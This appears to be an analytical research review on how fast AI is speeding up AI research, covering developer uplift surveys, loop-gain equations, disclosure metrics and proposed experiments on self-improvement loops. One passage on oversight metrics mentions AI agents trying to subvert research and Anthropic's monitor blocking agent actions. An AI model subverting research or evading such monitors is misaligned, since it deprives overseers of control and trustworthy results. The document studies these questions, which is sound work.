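Uplift is closer to the quantity used in the equations, because it measures output. The best-controlled evidence is from METR's 2025 trial, which randomly assigned whether experienced developers could use AI on each task in their own open-source projects. They took 19 per cent longer with AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown is out of date. The developers' misjudgement matters more, because nearly all the later evidence consists of people's estimates of their own speed-up.

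Cunningham and colleagues report that technical workers in METR's 2026 survey estimated the gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway. The two surveys asked different people about different tools, so the higher estimate in Anthropic's poll does not show that the gain is growing over time.

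Anthropic expects that the true uplift was somewhat less than fourfold. It notes that many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and it cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate their gains. Respondents also had to compare their output with what they would get done without AI, and some had not worked that way for months or years. They may also have reported their speedup only on the tasks AI helps with. Someone who writes code four times as fast, and spends 60 per cent of the week on code, gets only 1.8 times as much done overall.

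METR has criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey on similar grounds. Anthropic used the survey in a February 2026 risk report, which covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) concluded that the answers provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of the sample size, the framing and coarseness of the questions, and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. Calibration is also a problem for the Mythos Preview poll, even though its sample was a respectable size. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before full automation.

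The uplift still appears to be real. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, which would be odd if Claude were producing little useful code. But the range from 1.4 to 4 is wide, and a randomised trial with current models would be more informative than another survey.

### From uplift to loop gain

Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold figure to ask whether the loop already sustains itself. They first need a scale for capability, and define it as

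C = e^ECI

where e is, in this formula only, the mathematical constant 2.718. One more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index therefore multiplies C by about 2.7. The choice of scale does not affect the loop gain.

To find c, the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency, they compare the ECI scores of many models with the logarithm of their training compute. The slope is about 6.5. They then assume that a gain in efficiency is worth as much as the same gain in compute, so c is 6.5 too, and tripling efficiency adds about 7 points (6.5 × ln 3). With a return to research of about 1, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes

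1 × e × 6.5 > 1, or e > 1/6.5 = 0.154

Each ECI point must therefore raise research effort by about 15 per cent (strictly 17 per cent, because the required gain of 0.154 is logarithmic). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research that much more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues use the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. When Anthropic released the older model, studies had not established that AI helped engineers at all. If AI now multiplies research effort by four, the average gain per point is

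ln 4 / 16 = 0.087

or about 9 per cent, well short of the threshold. The same calculation works for other values of the uplift.

| Total uplift over 16 points | Gain per ECI point (e) | Loop gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.021 | 0.14 |
| 2 times | 0.043 | 0.28 |
| 4 times | 0.087 | 0.56 |
| 8 times | 0.130 | 0.84 |
| 11.7 times | 0.154 | 1.00 |

Even treating the eightfold rise in merged code as an equal rise in research effort would not be enough. The starting point also makes little difference. If AI had slowed Anthropic's staff in early 2025 as much as it slowed the developers in METR's trial, the total change would be 4.8-fold and the loop gain 0.63. The calculation mixes two models, since the staff were describing Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

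A bigger problem is that uplift is not research effort. Research also needs experimental compute, and a person who writes code four times as fast does not get four times as many chips. Suppose human labour accounts for a third of research effort, as the estimate of salary costs in the last section suggests. Quadrupling what people get done then raises effort by a factor of only

4^(1/3) = 1.59

and the loop gain drops from 0.56 to 0.19. This is probably somewhat too pessimistic, because a good assistant can also help researchers choose better experiments and waste less compute on faulty ones.

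The other main objection points the opposite way. The 9 per cent is an average over 16 points, whereas the condition concerns the next point. Cunningham and colleagues expect the elasticity to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Suppose the first 10 of the 16 points raised research effort only 1.3-fold, and the last 6 supplied the rest of the fourfold gain. Then

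e over the last 6 points = ln(4 / 1.3) / 6 = 0.187

which gives a loop gain of 1.22. The same total uplift can thus put the loop below the threshold on average and above it today. With labour at a third of effort, however, the figure falls back to 0.41.

The return to research matters as much. With a return of 2.1, the highest estimate in the last section, a steady fourfold uplift would give a loop gain of 1.18 if the uplift counted in full. If labour is a third of effort, the loop gain reaches only 0.85, even with both the high return and the recent rise. So the calibration gives decent reason to think that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but very little reason to think that it is far from becoming so.

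The spending method that Cunningham and colleagues proposed for e gives a second estimate:

e = γ × S

S is the share of the research budget that pays for running AI researchers. The exponent γ measures how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies of the old one, and older studies imply a value of 0.15 to 0.3 on the ECI scale. If γ is 0.3, a company would have to spend just over half of its research budget on running AI researchers for e to reach the threshold of 0.154. If γ is 0.15, even spending the whole budget would leave e slightly short. If S were 5 per cent, e would be about 0.01, far below the 0.087 from the staff poll.

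Neither route deserves much trust yet. The values of γ come from dividing the results of one study by those of another, and the two studies used different tasks and different generations of model. Companies keep the spending share secret. OpenAI's figure of $600 a day for its median researcher is a start, but calculating the share would require the average rather than the median, as well as the company's payroll and its spending on experiments.

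### Whether progress itself is faster

The pace of progress matters most, but it is the hardest result to attribute to AI, because research gets harder and companies keep adding staff and chips.

Anthropic thinks the evidence shows acceleration. It points out that METR's time horizon used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four. It also argues that acceleration would compound even if Claude never developed good research judgement, because most progress comes from routine cycles of scaling up, finding what breaks and fixing it. People would choose directions, which is a single-digit percentage of the work, and Claude would do the rest.

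This is a good argument for faster research but a weaker one for compounding gains. If choosing directions takes 5 per cent of the work and people do it no faster than before, Amdahl's law limits the overall speed-up to twentyfold. That would transform AI research, but it would be a one-time gain, and a shortage of compute could stop it well below that limit. For the gains to keep compounding, Claude would also have to get better at choosing directions, or the company would need some way to do without those choices.

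OpenAI is more cautious. Its findings are consistent with many staff members' impression that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress". But it expects the overall pace of research to rise less than its figures for code and experiments, because the work hardest to automate will become the bottleneck.

The most striking recent jump is in the ECI score that Anthropic calculated for Mythos Preview. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post about the model, discusses how far to believe that score. Anthropic may have tuned its models more closely to its internal benchmarks, which would inflate the score compared with Epoch AI's independent one. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, used a Claude Opus model as a common reference to convert the score to the public scale and found a smaller jump, which supports the case that progress continues at a fairly steady rate. The post's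 author had not verified Naam's analysis. The post also suggests that Mythos Preview may be larger than its predecessors, in which case later models could return to a slower pace once compute is back on trend.

By these equations, if efficiency triples each year, algorithms add about 7 ECI points a year. If doubling research effort doubles the speed of discovery, quadrupling all effort would at first raise that to about 29 points a year. This jump should be obvious within a year, even though research would then get harder. But if the fourfold uplift applies only to labour, and labour is a third of effort, the rate rises only to about 11 points. Changes in compute, release timing and errors in the index could easily hide an extra 4 points a year.

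A steady ECI trend would therefore be strong evidence against a fourfold rise in research effort, but only weak evidence against employees' reports that they get four times as much done. Ryan Greenblatt evidently thinks the difference matters. In the title of a piece listed in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he says he would radically shorten his forecasts if Mythos had really made Anthropic's employees four times as productive.

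### What companies could publish

Companies already have most of the missing numbers in their accounts, or could collect them fairly cheaply. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics to track how far AI R&D is automated and how that affects progress and human oversight. Several correspond to terms in the three-factor condition.

| Term | Metric | What a company would report | Main difficulty |
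|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed score | May require new training runs |
| Growth of research effort | Headcount; capital share | Researchers by seniority; compute as a share of research spending | Prices of chips and salaries change too |
| Effort's response to capability (e) | Controlled trials | Output of people, AI, and people with AI on the same tasks | Expensive, and hard to compare between years |
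| Share spent on AI researchers | Distribution of compute | Compute for running AI, for experiments and for training | Needs a system to classify every use |
| Work that still needs people | Time allocation | Researchers' hours by activity | Privacy |

Chan and colleagues think companies can track headcount, the distribution of compute and the capital share relatively easily. They warn that no single metric is reliable, since each can change for reasons unrelated to automation. For example, a company might raise its capital share just by building a larger cluster. Automation would be the more likely explanation if, at the same time, the share of compute used to run AI systems that do research rose and human researchers shifted their hours from coding to review.

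Some of their other metrics concern whether people can still oversee the work. A company would record how often AI-written code is faulty, how much AI influences major decisions, and how often it tries to subvert the research. Anthropic has begun to publish such figures. According to Raj, the company's automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 agent actions in August 2026. Oversight affects the loop's speed as well as its safety, because faulty work missed in review has to be found and redone later, and reviewing everything by hand takes time.

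For e itself, Cunningham and colleagues want a randomised trial of what extra capability adds. It would resemble the comparison of model 1 and model 2 in the first section, but with research teams using the models. If the newer model scored 2 points higher and its teams achieved 20 per cent more, the gain per point would be

ln 1.2 / 2 = 0.091

The trial would measure the present slope, which the 16-point average cannot, but it would have to run long enough to distinguish useful findings from mere activity. Differences between teams could easily hide a gain of this size, so a single small trial would provide little evidence.

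A much cheaper way to help with the dispute over compute bottlenecks would be to ask managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If they expected 10 per cent more progress from either alone but double the progress from both, that would suggest that adding many AI researchers to a fixed stock of chips would achieve little. These answers would again be opinions, but about a decision that managers make every time they draw up a budget.

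Commercial secrecy is the main obstacle to better public evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that this evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect the sensitive figures in confidence and perhaps publish industry-wide totals. OpenAI says that the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. The evaluators could then check the AI-graded figures by having people regrade a sample of the tasks.

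## Could early data predict an acceleration or a plateau?

Early data from a self-improvement loop are poor evidence of whether progress will accelerate or level off, because curves that end very differently can begin almost identically.

### Three curves with the same beginning

Suppose a company's algorithmic efficiency, A, starts at 1 and follows one of three curves:

hyperbolic: A = 1 / (1 − t)

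exponential: A = e^t

logistic: A = 20 / (1 + 19 · e^(−20t/19))

The logistic curve levels off at 20. All three curves start with the same growth rate. The unit of time, T, is how long efficiency would take to double if it kept increasing by the same amount each day as at the start. If efficiency initially grows threefold a year, T is about 11 months.

| t | Months | Hyperbolic | Exponential | Logistic |
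|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 2.00 | 1.65 | 1.64 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 5.00 | 2.23 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 11 | infinite | 2.72 | 2.62 |
| 3 | 33 | – | 20 | 11 |

After two months the hyperbolic, exponential and logistic curves are within 2.5 per cent of each other. After five and a half months the hyperbola is 21 per cent above the exponential, but the logistic still differs from the exponential by less than 1 per cent.

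Present measurements are much coarser than that and cannot distinguish efficiency growth of 2.5-fold a year from 3.5-fold. Over five and a half months, those two rates give gains of 1.52-fold and 1.77-fold, a range that rules out the hyperbola but includes both of the other curves. Published estimates run from 2.1-fold to tenfold a year, which gives gains of 1.4-fold to 2.9-fold over the same period and includes all three curves. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the 21 per cent gap corresponds to about 1.3 points, little more than the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

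Some of this error would cancel out if researchers measured efficiency every month by the same method, since a method that always overestimates efficiency by the same factor still gives the right growth rate. But no such series exists. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill explain that they have only an average growth rate for software, so they assume that progress has been constant, which means their estimate cannot detect a change in the rate.

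The hyperbola in the table also describes an unusually strong loop, in which doubling efficiency makes it rise four times as fast. In a weaker loop, with dA/dt = A^1.2, efficiency reaches 1.69 at t = 0.5, less than 3 per cent above the exponential, but still goes to infinity about four and a half years later.

Plateaus are harder to predict than explosions. Suppose a researcher knows the starting growth rate exactly and measures the logistic curve at t = 0.5 to within 1 per cent. The result is compatible with any ceiling from about 9 upwards, or with no ceiling. Forecasters therefore have to assume a ceiling. Davidson and Houlden assume that efficiency can rise by a factor of between a million and ten million billion after AI has automated AI research, and they run many simulations with values from that range. If the ceiling were a million times the starting efficiency, the logistic and exponential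 curves would differ at t = 0.5 by less than one part in a million.

Genewein and colleagues warn that uncertainty increases so fast under exponential or hyperbolic growth that a median forecast may be of little use for decisions.

### Choosing a scale, and outgrowing it

Whether a curve accelerates can also depend on how researchers measure progress. Suppose a model fails one task in every x, and x follows the hyperbola 1 / (1 − t). The model fails one task in 2 at t = 0.5, one in 10 at t = 0.9 and one in 100 at t = 0.99, so x heads for infinity. But the share of tasks it solves is

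1 − 1/x = t

which is a straight line from zero to 100 per cent. One researcher could report an explosion and another steady progress, and both would be describing the same model.

The loop gain is better to measure than the shape of a capability chart because it does not depend on the capability scale. But efficiency can accelerate while capability slows, if capability responds less and less to efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues think this response is roughly constant on their ECI-based scale, because ECI scores have risen almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute over many orders of magnitude.

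Tests also run out of difficult tasks. METR's time horizon is unreliable above about 16 hours. Suppose the best model's true horizon is 12 hours. It might double within four months, then again in three and again in two, or it might rise slowly to 17 hours and stop. Current tests would show 12 hours and then "at least 16" in both cases.

METR can add longer tasks, but it defines a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. At $150 an hour, the rate METR used for work on NanoGPT, one human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $24,000, and one attempt at each of 100 such tasks would cost $2.4 million. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would grow from 16 hours to 160 in a little over a year.

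The opposite error occurs when a test is still too hard. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. As its reliability on each step rises from 80 to 90 to 95 per cent, its success rate on the whole task rises from 11 to 35 to 60 per cent, so a steady reduction in mistakes looks like a sudden leap. Genewein and colleagues cite research suggesting that at least some apparent jumps in AI ability result from the metric used. A new benchmark could therefore make progress falsely appear to accelerate in its first year and plateau in its last.

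### Bends that come from outside the loop

Even a perfect measure of progress would not show why progress sped up or slowed down. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If cancellations like these left a company short of chips, its progress could level off without any change in its research loop. A large purchase of chips could likewise speed progress up. Forecasters have to subtract such effects, and their results depend heavily on how they do it.

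In the appendix to their article, Ho and Whitfill calculate a return to research of about 0.96 from the estimated growth of OpenAI's staff, OpenAI's compute and algorithmic efficiency. When they measure research effort by the number of published papers instead, their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models are all above one. Both methods leave a wide margin of error. If experimental compute accounts for two thirds of research effort and stays fixed while AI researchers multiply, the effective return drops to a third of each estimate, which puts all of them below one. Whitfill and Wu likewise fitted two models to one set of company data and got conflicting results about whether compute is a bottleneck.

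The small number of model generations also makes prediction difficult. A curve with three constants, for the starting level, the pace and the ceiling, can usually pass exactly through three points, leaving no data to test it. Small errors also matter more when there are few points. Suppose efficiency grows 1.73-fold between the first and second generations and 1.93-fold between the second and third, which is a real acceleration. If researchers overestimate the second generation's efficiency by 6 per cent, both steps appear to be about 1.83-fold and the acceleration disappears. Waiting for more generations helps, but a loop that has only just begun to amplify itself may be too slow to distinguish from ordinary progress, as Burtsev showed in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*.

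The main source of progress may change after a forecast is made. Epoch AI is unsure how much past progress came from data and how much from scale, and forecasters who don't know which source produced a trend also don't know which limit will end it. If scaffolds supplied most of the gains for two years and AI-built training data became the main source in the third, a curve fitted to the first two years could wrongly predict a plateau.

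### When a fit fails at a bend

Ordinary scaling laws have the same difficulty with bends, and there researchers can study it with far more data. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for curves that consist of several power laws joined together. With one bend, and in slightly changed notation, it is

y = a + b · x^(−p) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−q·f)

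Here y is the model's error and x is the amount of data or compute. The constant a is the error that remains however large x becomes, and b sets the starting height of the curve. The curve bends at x = d, and a smaller f makes the bend sharper. The part of the error above a falls as a power law, with exponent p well before the bend and p + q well after it.

Caballero and colleagues fitted this formula and four older ones to smaller training runs, then compared their predictions for larger runs. Theirs was the most accurate on 69 per cent of the image tasks and 75 per cent of the language tasks, while the next best formula was the most accurate on 14 and 10 per cent. Unlike the older formulas, it can also describe errors that temporarily rise as training is scaled up.

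However, the formula could not predict a sharp bend from the data before it. Caballero and colleagues trained small models to add four-digit numbers, using training sets of different sizes. Performance began to improve much faster at around 415 examples. The fitted curve predicted later results accurately only when the fit included runs with at least 720 examples, about 1.7 times the number at the bend, even though each point was an average of more than 1,000 training runs.

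The formula helps explain why. With a = 0, q = 1 and f = 0.1, the bend is fairly sharp. Halfway to the bend, the error is only 0.01 per cent lower than it would be without one. It is 3 per cent lower at nine tenths of the way, and 50 per cent lower at twice the distance. Someone with data only up to the halfway point would need extremely precise measurements to detect the coming bend. With a gradual bend (f = 1), the error at the halfway point would already be a third lower, so early data can be informative if the change is slow.

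Adding more bends to the formula does not solve the problem. A formula with one bend has six constants, and one with two bends has nine. Caballero and colleagues point out that a curve with enough segments can fit any smooth set of points. According to *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025), extrapolations from such formulas are inherently uncertain even when they predict reasonably well. A forecast should therefore give a range of curves and their probabilities, not just the best fit.

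A self-improvement loop would be even harder to extrapolate, because researchers cannot choose x or repeat a run without an experiment designed to allow it.

### Randomising compute and labour

Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments are now the most promising way to settle the dispute, because theory and the statistics of past progress can add little more. They propose, among other things, giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group improves its algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues would randomise the amount of labour as well. Labour and compute normally grow together, so varying them independently would let researchers measure how well one can replace the other.

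Such a trial would cost about $7 million in labour, excluding compute, if twenty teams of five people worked for three months at $150 an hour. The differences between teams would also have to be large. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, with equal weight on compute and researchers, a hundred times as many researchers on the same compute would raise research effort twofold if the two are hard to substitute for each other (σ = 0.5) and 30-fold if they are easy to substitute (σ = 2). Twice as many researchers would raise it only 1.33-fold and 1.46-fold respectively, so the trial would barely distinguish a severe bottleneck from a mild one.

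A survey that asks managers about having twice as many researchers has the same weakness and would reveal only an extreme bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues suggest making the trial cheaper by replacing human labour with AI labour. That would also make it affordable to test a tenfold or hundredfold difference in the amount of labour. The result would apply to the agents used in the trial, which is what matters most for a self-improvement loop. It might not hold for better agents, which could need fewer experiments and so depend less on compute.

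A trial with small budgets would also not show whether its discoveries work in frontier models. Ho and Whitfill propose separate experiments on how well algorithms carry over from small training runs to large ones. Testing this at the frontier takes as much compute as a frontier training run, so very few organisations could do it. Ho and Whitfill also want controlled tests of how much progress comes from data. If the share were large, they would consider a software-only explosion less likely.

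A commenter on the forum copy of their article doubts that such experiments would add much to existing machine learning research. The commenter would rather study what prevents AI from automating real research tasks, such as its need for large amounts of data or its difficulty with continual learning. Studying these barriers could help forecasters anticipate a bend in the trend, since removing one might suddenly let AI do much more of the work. But it would not measure how strongly AI improvements feed back into further improvements once AI can do the tasks.

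### Giving successive models the same task

A cheaper experiment would repeat METR's NanoGPT test with every new model, on the same starting code and machines and at several budgets, to measure how much a more capable model adds to research. Ten runs for each of five models, at $10,000 a run, would cost $500,000, plus the cost of checking the results.

Several budgets are necessary because they show how many copies of an old model are worth one new one. Suppose the new model scores 2 ECI points higher and achieves with $15,000 of computing what the old model needs $20,000 to achieve, at the same price of computing. Then

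γ = ln(20,000 / 15,000) / 2 = 0.14

This would replace the rough values of γ that Cunningham and colleagues use in their spending method for estimating e. If the old model cannot match the new one at any budget, then γ has no fixed value and the formula behind it is wrong.

Cunningham and colleagues would like such data for people, agents, and people working with agents on real problems in training language models. Data on the mixed teams would probably be the most informative, because companies work that way now, but salaries would add to the cost. The experiment would still not capture how research gets harder over time, since every model starts from the same code. That code would also have to stay secret, or later models might learn the solutions in training. Even a secret task would need replacing once models had found most of the available savings.

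### Running several generations at small scale

Only an experiment in which each model trains the next can produce the kind of curve that Genewein and colleagues want. Model 1 would train model 2 from a fixed base model, model 2 would train model 3, and so on for five rounds. The researchers would run this sequence ten times from the same starting point. In ten more runs, model 1 would do the training every time, as the original agent did in the Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison. If the first ten runs' lead over the second ten grew each round, better models would be producing better successors.

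This design would give researchers repeated histories, and they could vary the compute or the starting model between them. They could also fit a curve to the first three rounds of each history and test it on the last two. If each round cost $12,000, like the training project in *Athanor*, all 100 rounds would cost $1.2 million, a small sum for an AI company.

A model small enough to retrain this cheaply may be too weak to do the research. In *Athanor*, the agents were much stronger than the 4-billion-parameter model they trained. Researchers could start with a larger model, which would cost more, or study simpler loops in which a model only generates its own training problems. Training from the same base model each time would also limit the gains, so these loops might level off for reasons that would not apply to a company that can pretrain a new model.

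The experiment might miss the most important discoveries because of its small scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a literature review and small-scale tests by a team at the University of Chicago's XLab. The team found that the largest past algorithmic advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and had not simply been scaled up from small versions. A small loop could therefore run out of improvements long before a large one. Researchers could check this by running the experiment at three or four sizes to see whether the plateau rises with compute. However, each larger size would cost more, and the frontier would still lie outside the measured range.

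### Publishing the forecast first

A company or an outside group could test a proposed law on frontier models by publishing the law's forecast before the next generation appears. This takes almost no extra work if the measurements already exist. The forecast would have to give the formula, the data behind it and a range of results with probabilities. It should also state the assumed growth in staff and chips, so that others can recalculate the forecast if a company buys twice as many chips as expected.

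Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR study from August 2025 in which experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that growth in effective compute would speed up threefold by 2029. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave 8 per cent. These forecasts can turn out to be badly calibrated, but they don't describe a curve, so they can't be used to identify where progress would level off or which elasticity was wrong. Cunningham and colleagues also want better incentives to take part in prediction markets on AI progress. A market would collect more opinions, but it would have the same gaps unless it covered several dates and the inputs as well.

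If an exponential curve correctly predicted the next two generations, researchers could not tell from that alone whether the loop was exactly at its threshold or a growing supply of chips was boosting a weaker loop. Ruling out a plateau would take time. Researchers who could detect a 10 per cent difference in efficiency would need about 17 months to distinguish the exponential in the first table from the logistic with a ceiling of 20. By then, efficiency would have more than quadrupled on either curve.
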